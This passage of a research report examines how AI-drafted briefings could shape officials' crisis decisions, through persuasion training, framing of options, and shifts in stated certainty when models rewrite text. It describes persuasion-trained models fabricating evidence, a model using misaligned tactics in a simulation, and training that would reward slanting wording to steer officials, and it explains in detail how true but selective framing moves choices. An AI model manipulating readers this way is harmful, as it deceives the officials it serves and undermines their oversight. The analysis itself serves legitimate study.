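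Persuasive skill alone doesn't seem to help. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models worked with a judge to settle disagreements, and making the models more persuasive hardly improved the final answers.

An opponent isn't a complete safeguard either. In one run that Reedi and colleagues describe, instructions based on logic and data led for most of the 20 generations, but instructions based on deception overtook them in the last two. A judge who can't see the story has no sure way to tell a false quotation from a true one, even when the opponent objects. Reedi and colleagues warn against selecting for persuasion alone.

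A briefing usually reaches an official as a single draft, with no one in the room whose job is to argue against it, so it is closer to the case of the lone persuader. On this evidence, training a drafting model to persuade would be most dangerous in that arrangement.

### From a sceptical juror to a sceptical official

Wei and colleagues' main results come from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a check on a 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. The models that governments now buy are far larger and have had much more safety training. They may invent less, or invent things that are harder to catch. Size alone does not guarantee good behavior, since Wei and colleagues cite a simulated business in which Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. Nobody has published results from the Old Bailey training on a frontier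 model.

The simulated juror is an even weaker stand-in for a reader. Its scepticism came from a paragraph of instructions, and it could not ask for the handwritten note. A second AI juror from another developer gave similar results, which shows only that the finding doesn't depend on one model. People may also respond to argument differently than AI models do, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates.

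The claim that a sceptical official would lead a drafting model to fabricate more is therefore an inference, not a finding. The inference is strongest where the official's reactions feed back into training. If an agency trains on which drafts changed her mind, and only dramatic evidence does, training rewards the model for supplying dramatic evidence. The inference is weaker, but still plausible, within a single session. A staff officer who tells a persuasion-trained model that the minister won't accept the war warning without direct proof has said much the same thing as the juror who wanted a confession.

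Scepticism could also have the opposite effect. If an official asks to see the intercept and her staff look for it, they can discover that it was invented, which the juror could not do. If failed checks count against a draft in training, her doubts would push the model towards the evidence. The effect of scepticism probably depends on whether the reader checks the new evidence or merely asks for more.

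## How framing changes choices in a crisis

A draft can also change an official's choice without containing invented facts. Psychologists call it a framing effect when describing the same facts or options differently changes a person's choice.

Writers can frame the choices in an options paper in several ways. They can word an outcome as lives saved or as lives lost without changing the information. They can stress some true facts and drop others, so the official knows less than she thinks. Or they can add, remove and reorder the options, which changes what she compares. Most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public answering hypothetical questions. A few experiments tested intelligence agents, military officers or accountants, but none of the experiments described below tested ministers or heads of government.

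### An evacuation paper in two wordings

Suppose rebels have surrounded an embassy compound with 600 people inside. A convoy leaving tonight can take 200 of them to safety, and the rebels will kill the other 400. If everyone waits for an airlift instead, there is a one-in-three chance that all 600 get out and a two-in-three chance that nobody does. The staff could put either row of this table in the options paper.

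| Wording | Convoy tonight | Wait for the airlift |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that no one will be saved |
| Losses | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that no one will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die |

The outcomes are the same in both rows, and each option saves 200 people on average. An official who prefers the convoy in one row should therefore prefer it in the other.

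This is adapted from a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. As Reyna (2018) recounts in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, most people chose the sure option when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but most people in a similar group chose the gamble when they were described in terms of deaths.

The effect has held up well, though it doesn't always change which option most people choose. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults problems of this type about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard descriptions, people took the gamble in 23.8% of choices worded as gains and 47.5% of those worded as losses. The loss wording about doubled how often people gambled, but they still chose the sure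 option slightly more than half the time.

### Why the wording can reverse the choice

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size. In a common version, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. In the full theory, people also misjudge probabilities, but the reversal appears without that assumption.

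When the paper speaks of lives saved, the values are:

Convoy: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

Airlift: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

When it speaks of deaths, they are:

Convoy: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439

Airlift: −2.25 × 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ −418

So the official picks the convoy in the first case and the airlift in the second. The choice reverses because of the 0.88 exponent. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so the gamble looks poor in the first case. In the second, the gamble looks attractive because losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400. The extra weight on losses doesn't contribute to the reversal, since 2.25 multiplies both options equally.

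The same formula shows how close the options must be for the wording to matter. Let p be the chance that the airlift succeeds. An official who reads about lives saved will wait for the airlift only if p is above (1/3)^0.88, or about 38%. One who reads about deaths will wait if 1 − p is below (2/3)^0.88, or about 70%, so p need only be above about 30%. The wording therefore changes an official's choice only when p is between about 30% and 38%.

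Inside that range, a bad choice loses up to 28 lives on average. At 38%, the airlift saves 228 people on average, but the gains wording can still lead her to choose the convoy, which saves 200. The range is eight points wide, and no staff could estimate an airlift's chance of success that precisely during a siege. If their estimate is "somewhere between a quarter and a half", the numbers won't show which option is better, and the wording might decide her choice.

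Staff can also move the reference point without mentioning deaths. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, give the example of a politician who has promised to cut unemployment from 10% to 8% and so experiences the current 10% as a loss. An evacuation paper that opens with "Our objective is to bring all 600 home" could have a similar effect. The official would then see the convoy as a failure to save 400 people, even if the rest of the paper were worded in terms of lives saved.

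### Choosing which true facts to mention

The standard problem has a flaw that makes it more relevant to options papers. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that the sure option gives only part of its outcome, while the gamble gives both of its possible outcomes in full. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, just as "400 people will die" omits the 200 survivors. The usual result therefore mixes the effect of wording with the effect of omission.

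DeKay separated the two by testing every combination of full and partial descriptions. The table gives some of the results, with the descriptions rewritten for 600 lives.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 200 saved | 2/3 chance none saved | 11.3% |
| Gains | 200 saved, 400 not saved | Both outcomes | 25.0% |
| Gains | 400 not saved | 1/3 chance 600 saved | 62.0% |
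| Losses | 200 do not die | 2/3 chance 600 die | 20.7% |
| Losses | 200 do not die, 400 die | Both outcomes | 34.9% |
| Losses | 400 die | 1/3 chance none die | 82.3% |

When the descriptions were complete, changing the wording from gains ("saved") to losses ("die") raised the share choosing the gamble by about 10 percentage points. Earlier, much smaller studies had mostly found no effect in that case. When DeKay kept the gains wording and changed only which half of each outcome the text mentioned, the share rose from 11.3% to 62.0%, an increase about five times as large.

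By trying every version, a drafter who wanted the official to take the gamble could raise the share choosing it from 11.3% to 82.3% using only true sentences. An actual options paper would seldom leave out the chance of success entirely, but a one-paragraph version for a busy official or a headline might.

Selected facts can also mislead when the choice involves no gamble. The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes was partly about a strength test. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) reports that the CIA spun the tubes until they broke, at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions per minute. A working centrifuge would have run at about 90,000. A briefing could truthfully report that the tubes survived speeds above the speed a centrifuge needs, and most readers would take that as evidence of a nuclear programme.

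Experts at the Department of Energy drew the opposite conclusion from the same test, because a centrifuge has to run at that speed continuously. One expert compared the centrifuge to a car engine, which can briefly reach 6,500 revolutions per minute but can't keep that up on a drive across the country. An official needed that comparison far more than the numbers. The example shows how a true figure can mislead, but not how much this one influenced anyone in 2002.

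### Why experience may not help

Reyna, a psychologist at Cornell University, predicted that professionals would not see through framing. Her fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store information both as exact details and as a gist, or simple meaning, and that adults prefer to decide by the gist when it favours one option.

When the evacuation paper describes the options in terms of lives saved, the gist of the convoy is that some people will be saved, and the gist of the airlift is that either some will be saved or none will. Readers prefer the convoy because saving some people is better than saving none. When the paper describes the options in terms of deaths, the gist of the convoy is that some people will certainly die, and the gist of the airlift is that perhaps no one will, so readers prefer the airlift. Reyna argues that people rely more on the gist as they gain experience, because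 experts have learned which distinctions matter and no longer work through every detail.

She and three colleagues tested the prediction on American intelligence agents in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014). They gave 30 problems, each worded as gains and as losses, to agents, college students and older adults who had left college. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their choices, so an agent's stated confidence may not be a sign that framing had little effect. The older adults fell in between. When the researchers altered the experiment to test the gist explanation, the students looked as biased as the agents.

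The result is striking, but it comes from only 36 agents, all from one unnamed federal agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*. Most were special agents with an average of seven years' service, according to the association's *Spooky Judgments*. Special agents usually investigate cases. They are closer to national security work than students are, but they don't do the job of an analyst who writes briefings or a minister who reads them. The agents also volunteered, so they may not have been typical even of their own agency.

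Larger samples support the weaker claim that expertise gives little protection. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) tested 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. The accountants showed framing effects even though they work with numbers and their training covers the theory of rational choice. These effects were no smaller on a business problem than on the disease problem. Students who scored higher on a test of careful thinking showed larger effects than those who scored lower.

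Kuehnhanss and colleagues used policy problems like those European officials face and found that education and experience made no consistent difference. But they also cite a review of 136 framing studies, which suggested that experts are susceptible, though perhaps less so than students. Together, the studies make it unlikely that senior officials are immune to framing. The evidence that they are more susceptible than other people is much weaker.

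A preference for the gist can also be sensible. Reyna points out that a person who faces a choice once can't count on the averages working out, so it can be wise to refuse any chance of catastrophe. In her research, adults and teenagers who showed the usual framing effects reported taking fewer unhealthy risks in everyday life. For a head of government who will face one such siege in a career, "some people will certainly get out" may be a good reason to choose the convoy. But the person who writes the briefing paper can supply that gist, and so can supply the leader's reason for choosing.

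### Officers deciding on an airstrike

The experiment closest to a military crisis is in Roblyer's doctoral dissertation, *When Do Their Casualties Count?* (2009). Roblyer asked more than 195 officers and civilian defence employees whether to approve an airstrike in an invented war. Participants were attending senior military courses and had about 15 years of service on average. The officers were majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, and many held a rank at which officers write options papers for generals.

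Roblyer varied the target (a meeting of low-level fighters or one of deputy commanders), the number of civilians the strike would probably kill (5 or 30), and whether the introduction described the war as going well or badly. In the version where it was going well, American forces had superior firepower and falling casualties, and the rebels' supply line seemed broken.

Participants supported the strike more when the target was valuable and less when more civilians would die. The state of the war made a difference only in the hardest dilemma, with deputy commanders as the target and 30 civilians at risk. In that case, officers who read that their side was losing were more willing to strike and less sensitive to the civilian deaths. In a second experiment, Roblyer let participants choose which information to read and when to decide, and the overall results were similar.

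This test varies more than wording, because winning and losing are different facts. Killing the enemy's deputy commanders may really be worth more to an army in trouble. But in most wars, the staff writing the background paragraph of an options paper could find facts for either a hopeful version or a gloomy one. One staff might lead with the broken supply line and another with last week's casualties. Both could be accurate, and on this evidence they might get different answers to the same hard question.

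Roblyer also looked for the pattern in real decisions, using data on more than 2,300 days of the second intifada. After he controlled for the numbers of militants killed and of targeted killings, each attack in Jerusalem, Tel Aviv or Haifa over the previous three days was associated with about 20% more Palestinian civilian deaths from Israeli operations. He takes this as a sign that leaders who felt they were losing accepted more harm to civilians. The army may also have launched more or larger operations after an attack in a big city, or acted in anger. The data can't separate these explanations because they don't include any record of what the officials read or believed.

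Other experiments better isolate the effect of wording on military choices, but their participants were members of the public. Berejikian and Zwald, two political scientists, presented online participants with a series of hypothetical crises in which one country tries to deter an attack on an ally. Rewording the possible outcomes of the military options changed how much risk people would accept, and so how willing they were to escalate. That would matter to a government that watches opinion polls during a crisis, but it is only indirect evidence of how wording affects officials.

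### The list of options

The earlier options paper on the two submarines offered a choice between saying nothing, calling in the ambassador and sending a destroyer. If the staff wanted the destroyer, they could replace the other two options with "withdraw the fleet" and "sink both submarines". The destroyer would then seem the moderate choice between two unacceptable ones, even though its description was unchanged. An official could still ask about calling in the ambassador, but she would have to think of it herself while considering the three options in front of her.

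A less obvious method is to add an option that nobody will pick. The staff keep the ambassador on the list but add a second, older destroyer that costs as much as the first and arrives two days later. Marketing researchers call this a decoy. The newer ship is clearly better than the older one, which gives the official an easy reason to choose it, while the list has no worse version of the ambassador option. Under standard theories of rational choice, adding a decoy should not change how she ranks the other options. Research on decoys has mostly involved shoppers, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to an official choosing between a warship and a diplomatic protest.

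Staff can also write a default into the paper, such as "The destroyer will sail at 06:00 unless you direct otherwise." The official then has to act to stop the ship, and running out of time has the same effect as approving its departure. Some defaults are necessary in a crisis, when waiting for a signature could be the worst option, but whoever drafts one decides what happens if the official doesn't get to the paper.

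The order of the options doesn't fully explain the framing effect. Earlier experiments often listed the sure option first, which can enlarge the effect, but DeKay randomized which option came first and found the effect in both orders. An official reading a list of six options on a phone may still give the first one more attention than the last.

Fuzzy-trace theory suggests a subtler way to slant a list. Broniatowski describes a choice between striking a suspected nuclear programme, with some chance that the strike is unjustified, and holding back, with some chance that the enemy gets the bomb. Both options have the same gist, "some chance of a very bad outcome", so the official has to turn to the details. Most real crises are probably like this. A drafter can spare the official that work by leaving the risk out of one option. A drafter who lists everything that could go wrong with holding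 back, but writes only that the strike "will destroy the facility", creates a contrast between certainty and danger that the evidence doesn't support.

Certainty itself can strongly influence choices. In a well-known problem by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $390,000 more on average, yet many people take the sure million. The accountants tested by Reyna and colleagues chose much as the students did. An official could likewise favor an option described with "will" over one described with "will almost certainly", even though the wording may differ only because different staff officers wrote the paragraphs.

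### When a model writes or shortens the paper

A summary has to leave something out, and the full description of an option is an obvious place to cut. "The convoy will save 200 people and leave 400 to die" becomes "the convoy will save 200 people", or "the convoy will leave 400 to die". In DeKay's experiment, choices differed by about 10 points between the gain and loss wordings when people read both halves of the sure option, and by about 24 when they read only one. If officials respond similarly, a model that cuts a page to a paragraph could strengthen a framing effect without favouring either option, simply by keeping whichever half came first. That would be an ordinary side effect of shortening, which human aides produce too.

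An agency would be doing impact tuning if it trained a model on whether officials picked the option their staff recommended. The model could learn to mention survivors when the staff preferred a sure option and deaths when they preferred a gamble. It could also learn which options to omit. A penalty for false claims, like the one in the Old Bailey experiment, wouldn't discourage this, and the effects in DeKay's table are large enough for training to reward their use.

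*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gives agencies a reason for caution if they hope to catch framing effects by testing drafts on simulated officials. It compared 20 AI models with people and with a perfectly rational chooser on risky decisions. The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. The reasoning models tended to choose rationally, and the order of the options and the switch between gains and losses had little effect on them.

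A reasoning model may make the same choice whether the paper says people will be "saved" or will "die". This helps anyone who wants the model's own recommendation on the evacuation. As a stand-in for a human reader, however, the model could pass both versions as equivalent when an intelligence agent would choose differently after reading each. In training, a drafting model that practises on such readers has little to gain from switching between "saved" and "die", but one that learns from real officials' choices could quickly discover that the wording affects them. A model whose own choices don't depend on the frame can still write a heavily framed paper if someone asks it for the strongest case.

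### Laboratory puzzles and real crises

These puzzles may not resemble a crisis. They give exact probabilities, both options save the same number of people on average, and nobody's career is at stake. Participants also decide alone, whereas officials tend to decide after group discussion, which may weaken or strengthen the effect.

This is partly right, especially about reference points. In the laboratory, the researcher sets the reference point by writing the problem. Berejikian and Zwald note that prospect theory doesn't explain how people choose one in real life, where it may depend on what they are used to or even on events they have only imagined. An official who has followed the siege for a week may already count the 600 as lost. The convoy would then look like a gain to her even if the briefing paper described the outcome as 400 people dying.

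Some researchers also doubt that the two wordings mean the same thing to a sensible reader. "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", in which case the convoy is the better option, and "400 people will die" can mean "at least 400", in which case it is the worse one. A staff officer's choice of words may also carry a hint. DeKay's complete descriptions account for all 600 people, which removes most of the ambiguity, and the effect shrank by more than half when he used them. So misreading may explain a good part of the classic result, but not the 10 points that remained. Misreading could also still affect choices based on options papers, which are full of incomplete descriptions.

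Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a study of a Swiss referendum that found framing effects among voters making a real decision. A voter has much less at stake than a minister, but the result shows that framing can affect choices outside a questionnaire.

Studies also fairly often find no framing effect. Kuehnhanss and colleagues could not reproduce a well-known result in which wording changed people's choices between unemployment and inflation. *Education and Decision-Making*, a study of Chinese students with training in economics and finance, found no effect on one problem and a strong one on another. It attributes the first result to the students' skill with numbers, which fits poorly with the accountants' results. Even in the original disease problem, the effect weakens when the same person sees both wordings, because some people notice that they are equivalent.

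The effect of wording also seems to depend on what the decision is about. According to Kuehnhanss and colleagues, a change of wording usually reverses the majority in problems about human lives. In problems about money or public property, it tends only to make an existing majority larger or smaller, and the economic problems they tested mostly followed that pattern. On that evidence, slanted wording is more likely to change a decision about an evacuation or a hostage rescue than one about sanctions or a defence budget.

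## How stated confidence affects officials' judgment

The wording a briefing uses to convey its authors' certainty can change a decision even when the facts and options stay the same. The best evidence comes from surveys of national security officials, mostly mid-career officers, who resemble the readers of real briefings more closely than the public does. But research on how AI models handle uncertainty mostly uses scientific and medical texts, and the people who read AI text in the experiments below were not officials.

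### Probability and confidence

Probability is the chance that a claim is true. Intelligence agencies use "confidence" to mean how sound the basis for a probability estimate is. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that an analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because careful research shows a tied race, or because she hasn't studied the race at all.

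The difference between probability and confidence affected a decision in 2007, when CIA Director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush on a reactor in Syria. By Hayden's account, he had no real doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but he could offer that judgment only with low confidence because analysts couldn't find the other parts of the programme. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and decided not to strike. A draft that said only "almost certainly part of a weapons programme" would have stated the probability correctly but left out Bush's reason for not striking.

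A fluent draft can easily lose the distinction between how likely a judgment is and how good its sources are. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that a foreign navy is preparing an exercise, and they base this mostly on one agent's reports. A good editor might approve the sentence "Cancelled leave indicates that the navy is preparing an unannounced exercise" because it is clear, but it omits both the 30% chance that the navy is not preparing one and the reliance on one agent. Adding "with high confidence" could make it worse, because some readers would take that to mean 90% likely and others that the sources are good.

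Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable analysts disagree, and how much the estimate could change with more work. In 2016 they asked 223 officials at the US National War College to consider three invented decisions, including a raid to free hostages. They randomly varied the probability that the intelligence was right and a short phrase describing each part of confidence.

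All three phrases affected the officials' answers, beyond the effect of the probability. Officials' willingness to delay averaged 4.31 on a seven-point scale when analysts agreed with each other and didn't expect to learn more, and at least 5.01 in every other combination. Officials therefore seem to use this information even when they get it in a single sentence.

### When officials feel sure

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is the largest study of officials' own certainty. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials attending four military colleges, from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians. They estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 judgments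 in all.

With that many answers, Friedman could measure calibration, or how closely the officials' stated probabilities matched the share of statements that were true. If officials were perfectly calibrated, 90% of the statements they rated at 90% would be true.

| What officials said | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |
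| "Almost certain" | 68% |

Suppose an official should order the boarding of a ship only if there is more than a 75% chance that it carries nuclear components. She feels 90% sure and gives the order. If she is as overconfident as the officials in the survey, the claims she feels 90% sure of are true only 57% of the time, so she should have waited. Feeling certain wouldn't have helped much, since officials who answered 0% or 100% were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

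A briefing that gave a 60% probability could stop an official from acting on a conclusion she already favored, provided she trusted the briefing more than her own impression. If it left out "probably" and stated the conclusion as fact, it would make her favor that conclusion more strongly.

Friedman scored each official with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, averaged over all the questions. Truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0, so a person who gives 75% to a true statement scores

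(1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625.

Lower is better. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% every time scores exactly 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. They did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. For judgments at 90% that prove true 57% of the time, the average score is

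0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.354.

That is slightly worse than picking probabilities at random, which scores about 0.335. If the same officials had said 57%, they would have scored about 0.245 with no extra knowledge.

### A lean towards yes

The errors were larger at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Estimates of 90% were off by 33 percentage points, while estimates of 10% were off by 22. Friedman's wording of the questions may have caused this difference, so he ran an experiment inside the survey. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. These claims can't both be true, so the two groups' average estimates should total no more than 100%.

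Across 280 pairs of questions like this, the averages added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the pairs. Apparently, officials either found it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false, or tended to agree with whatever statement was in the question.

If the extra ten points divide evenly, each claim gains about five points just from being stated. That matters for briefings because a key judgment normally states a single claim. "The navy is preparing for war" and "The navy is preparing an exercise" could each get a small boost unrelated to the evidence. Friedman recommends spreading the probability over several explanations, which might have helped in assessing Iraq's aluminium tubes.

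### Two minutes of training

Friedman also tested a remedy. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. The explanation included a graph of the earlier results. These officials scored 0.274 on average, and the 643 who had not read it scored 0.291.

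The improvement took little effort to produce and is probably real, and about 91% of it came from added caution. Answers were on average 23 points from 50%, down from 28. But the trained group still did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. Officials took the survey immediately after the training, so the study can't show whether the caution would last until their next crisis.

### Words and numbers

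In experiments with 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found no sign that percentages made officials more willing to take risks. Many intelligence officers distrust percentages because a figure like 65% can make a guess look scientific. If that worry is right, percentages should increase officials' willingness to take risks.

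Officials read about proposed actions, including a raid to free three aid workers held by ISIS in Syria. One version of the raid scenario said it was "likely" that the hostages were at the compound and "very likely" that special forces could bring them out alive if they were there. The other gave these probabilities as 65% and 80%. Officials then rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

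Among 199 officials at one college, average support for the hostage raid was 5.33 when the odds were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The effect was weaker among 208 officials at the other college, who read three scenarios with good, middling or poor odds. Numbers hardly changed their overall support, but lowered it by 0.92 points for the middling-odds raid that the first college had also read about. The effect is clearest for that scenario, and in a larger sample of the public it was also strongest when the odds were middling.

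One possible reason is that numbers let the reader combine the risks. The chance of bringing the hostages home is

0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52,

or little better than a coin toss. "Likely" and "very likely" sound more promising, and a reader can't multiply them without first guessing what they mean. Friedman and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they accept that the officials may just have been wary of numbers. Either way, a drafter who wanted the raid to go ahead would do better to use words.

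Numbers worked less well when officials had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, officials who answered 35 questions in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases such as "very likely". The size of the gap depends on how the phrases are converted into numbers, and one method reduced it to 6%. The gap arose because officials using percentages gave more extreme answers. There was no clear gap among the better-performing half of the officials, so training might remove it.

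Verbal phrases look less safe in Friedman's larger survey, where statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The two experiments suggest having a well-trained analyst make the estimate for a briefing and then giving the official the number. A model could add percentages to a vague draft in seconds, but the official would then be cautious about figures that no analyst had estimated.

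### What happens to doubt when a model rewrites a text

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reword scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. In one example, a report said lung disease might explain a feature on an X-ray, and the model's version said it did. Another model judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain. Human raters often disagreed about this, but the judging model matched their average opinion better than a typical rater did.

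When the models merely paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, but the direction varied by model, as the results for news-story rewrites show.

| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
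| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Companies have since released newer models, and an agency would have to test the one it uses to know whether it raises or lowers certainty more often. Understating certainty is also a fault, because an official who reads "might" where the evidence supports "will" may wait too long to act.

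A briefing could pass through a model several times if the analyst, the editor and a front-office aide each ask for a tighter version. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having models repeatedly paraphrase their own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain than the originals after one round, and 40% of them after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. In another test on 500 whole abstracts, models raised the certainty of a claim 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it, although the researchers checked that test less thoroughly against human judgment.

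A summary can also make a claim broader than the evidence supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity such as "75% of patients", moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into advice. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts. The models tested are now old, and the Claude models among them did much better than the rest.

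Turning a finding into advice would be a serious fault in a briefing, which by convention contains no recommendations. Changing "patients benefit from this therapy" to "doctors should recommend this therapy" is like changing "the navy is moving" to "the fleet should respond".

Some doubt disappears earlier, when speech becomes text. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that AI summaries of Japanese videos tended to remove speakers' conversational hesitations, while formal expressions of doubt held steady or rose slightly. An agent who tells her handler "I think so, maybe, I only heard it once" might appear in the report as a source who "indicated" something.

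Keeping the original word may not preserve its meaning either. A study of words like "maybe" and "almost certain", described by one of its researchers in Fortune (2026), found that chatbots often attach different odds to them than people do. Official rules assign percentages to some of these words, but a model may not follow those rules unless someone checks.

### Why models drop doubt and whether instructions help

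Training on human approval probably contributes to the changes models make when rewriting text. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer confident answers, whether or not they are correct. Belem and colleagues caution that this research covers answers to questions, so it doesn't prove that the same training causes the changes in rewriting. Models may also have learned the habit from journalists, who often remove hedges.

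*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites further findings that models asked to state their confidence averaged 94%, however good their explanations were, and that they were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. An official would most need those explanations in such situations.

Asking models to be careful helps only partly. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the models became more likely to draw broad conclusions. Belem and colleagues explicitly told models to preserve certainty, which nearly removed the lean towards overconfidence, but about 40% of the rewrites still raised or lowered the certainty. An agency that checked only the average would think it had solved the problem, even though individual briefings could still overstate or understate certainty.

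### How readers respond to confident AI text

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the tone of an AI's answer affects readers' beliefs. Wu and colleagues gave 304 American adults AI answers about factual claims and opinions, varying the tone of each answer while keeping its content the same. They then measured on a 100-point scale how far each reader moved towards the AI's position.

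| Tone of the answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, but...") | 10.6 points |
| Plain, with no sign of doubt or emphasis | 15.6 points |
| Emphatic ("undoubtedly") | 13.2 points |

In this experiment, plain statements shifted readers' beliefs the most, about 50% more than hedged ones. Emphatic statements also shifted beliefs more than hedged ones, but weren't clearly better at making people change sides. The most persuasive version of a briefing may therefore contain no emphatic language that a sceptical official could notice. The model wrote plain, unhedged text by default.

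The shifts were larger when readers began with weak opinions, as officials often do in a new crisis. Expressing doubt in a briefing helps only when the doubt matches the evidence. In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so readers who changed their views less because of a hedge ended up further from the truth.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives some support to understating certainty to correct for overconfident readers. In its experiment with 300 people, some saw probabilities from an overly cautious AI, while others saw well-calibrated probabilities or plain yes-or-no predictions. The overly cautious AI improved people's own calibration. In a briefing, though, a drafter who understated certainty would be choosing a number for its effect on the official, who might already be discounting it herself. If the evidence supports 80%, the drafter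 writes 70% and the official mentally reduces that to 60%, she could fail to act on a well-founded warning.

### Survey answers and staffed decisions

The surveys may not reflect how officials make real decisions, which take days, involve many people and go through review. Friedman accepts this and says that the data measure intuition. He also cites studies of real intelligence work, which give a more mixed picture. Canadian analysts were systematically underconfident in 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East. A study of 199 American judgments on nuclear proliferation found that early ones were quite overconfident and later ones were better, while another of 99 American forecasts found errors in both directions.

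Those studies are good evidence that a careful institution can produce better-calibrated estimates than its members do on their own, but they cover the people who write assessments. An official may have only a few minutes to read one, and Friedman notes that the most senior officials rarely use the structured methods their analysts do. He also argues that first impressions anchor later judgment, and that groups can reinforce a shared bias as well as correct it. So the survey results are probably a better guide to the officials who read briefings than to the finished briefings, though they don't measure how an official's certainty changes after she reads one.

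How overconfident people appear also depends on the questions. Friedman found that officials were more overconfident than the volunteers in a large forecasting project, but those volunteers answered different questions. People recruited online who took one of the same surveys as the officials were about as overconfident as they were. Most officials didn't know the answers to most of the questions, and they might do much better on a country they had followed for years. The 57% figure is a reason to be cautious about firm impressions, but it shouldn't be used to correct every judgment of 90%.

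That caution also applies to Friedman's practical advice. He suggests treating "likely" as closer to 60% than 90%, even when the judgment comes from someone else. This would be sensible for a colleague's hunch but would make a forecast from the underconfident Canadian analysts less accurate. To know how much to discount a briefing, an official needs the track record of the people who made the estimate and some assurance that the software did not change it.

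## Whether staff and officials catch a slanted AI draft

A staff officer and a senior official each have a chance to catch a slanted draft before it affects a decision. The staff officer who edits it can open the reports behind it and ask the analyst what she left out. The senior official can usually rely only on the draft itself and the person who delivers it.

The official's review adds less protection when the official and the staff officer notice the same faults. Suppose the officer catches half of all slanted drafts and the official, reading alone, would catch one in five. If their catches were independent, 40% of slanted drafts would get past both (0.5 × 0.8). But if the official notices only crude faults that the officer has already caught, 50% would get through.

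The evidence on editing comes from members of the public who wrote with AI help. Most of the evidence on accepting a machine's advice also comes from the public, and the rest comes from one experiment with army cadets.

### Writing alongside a slanted model

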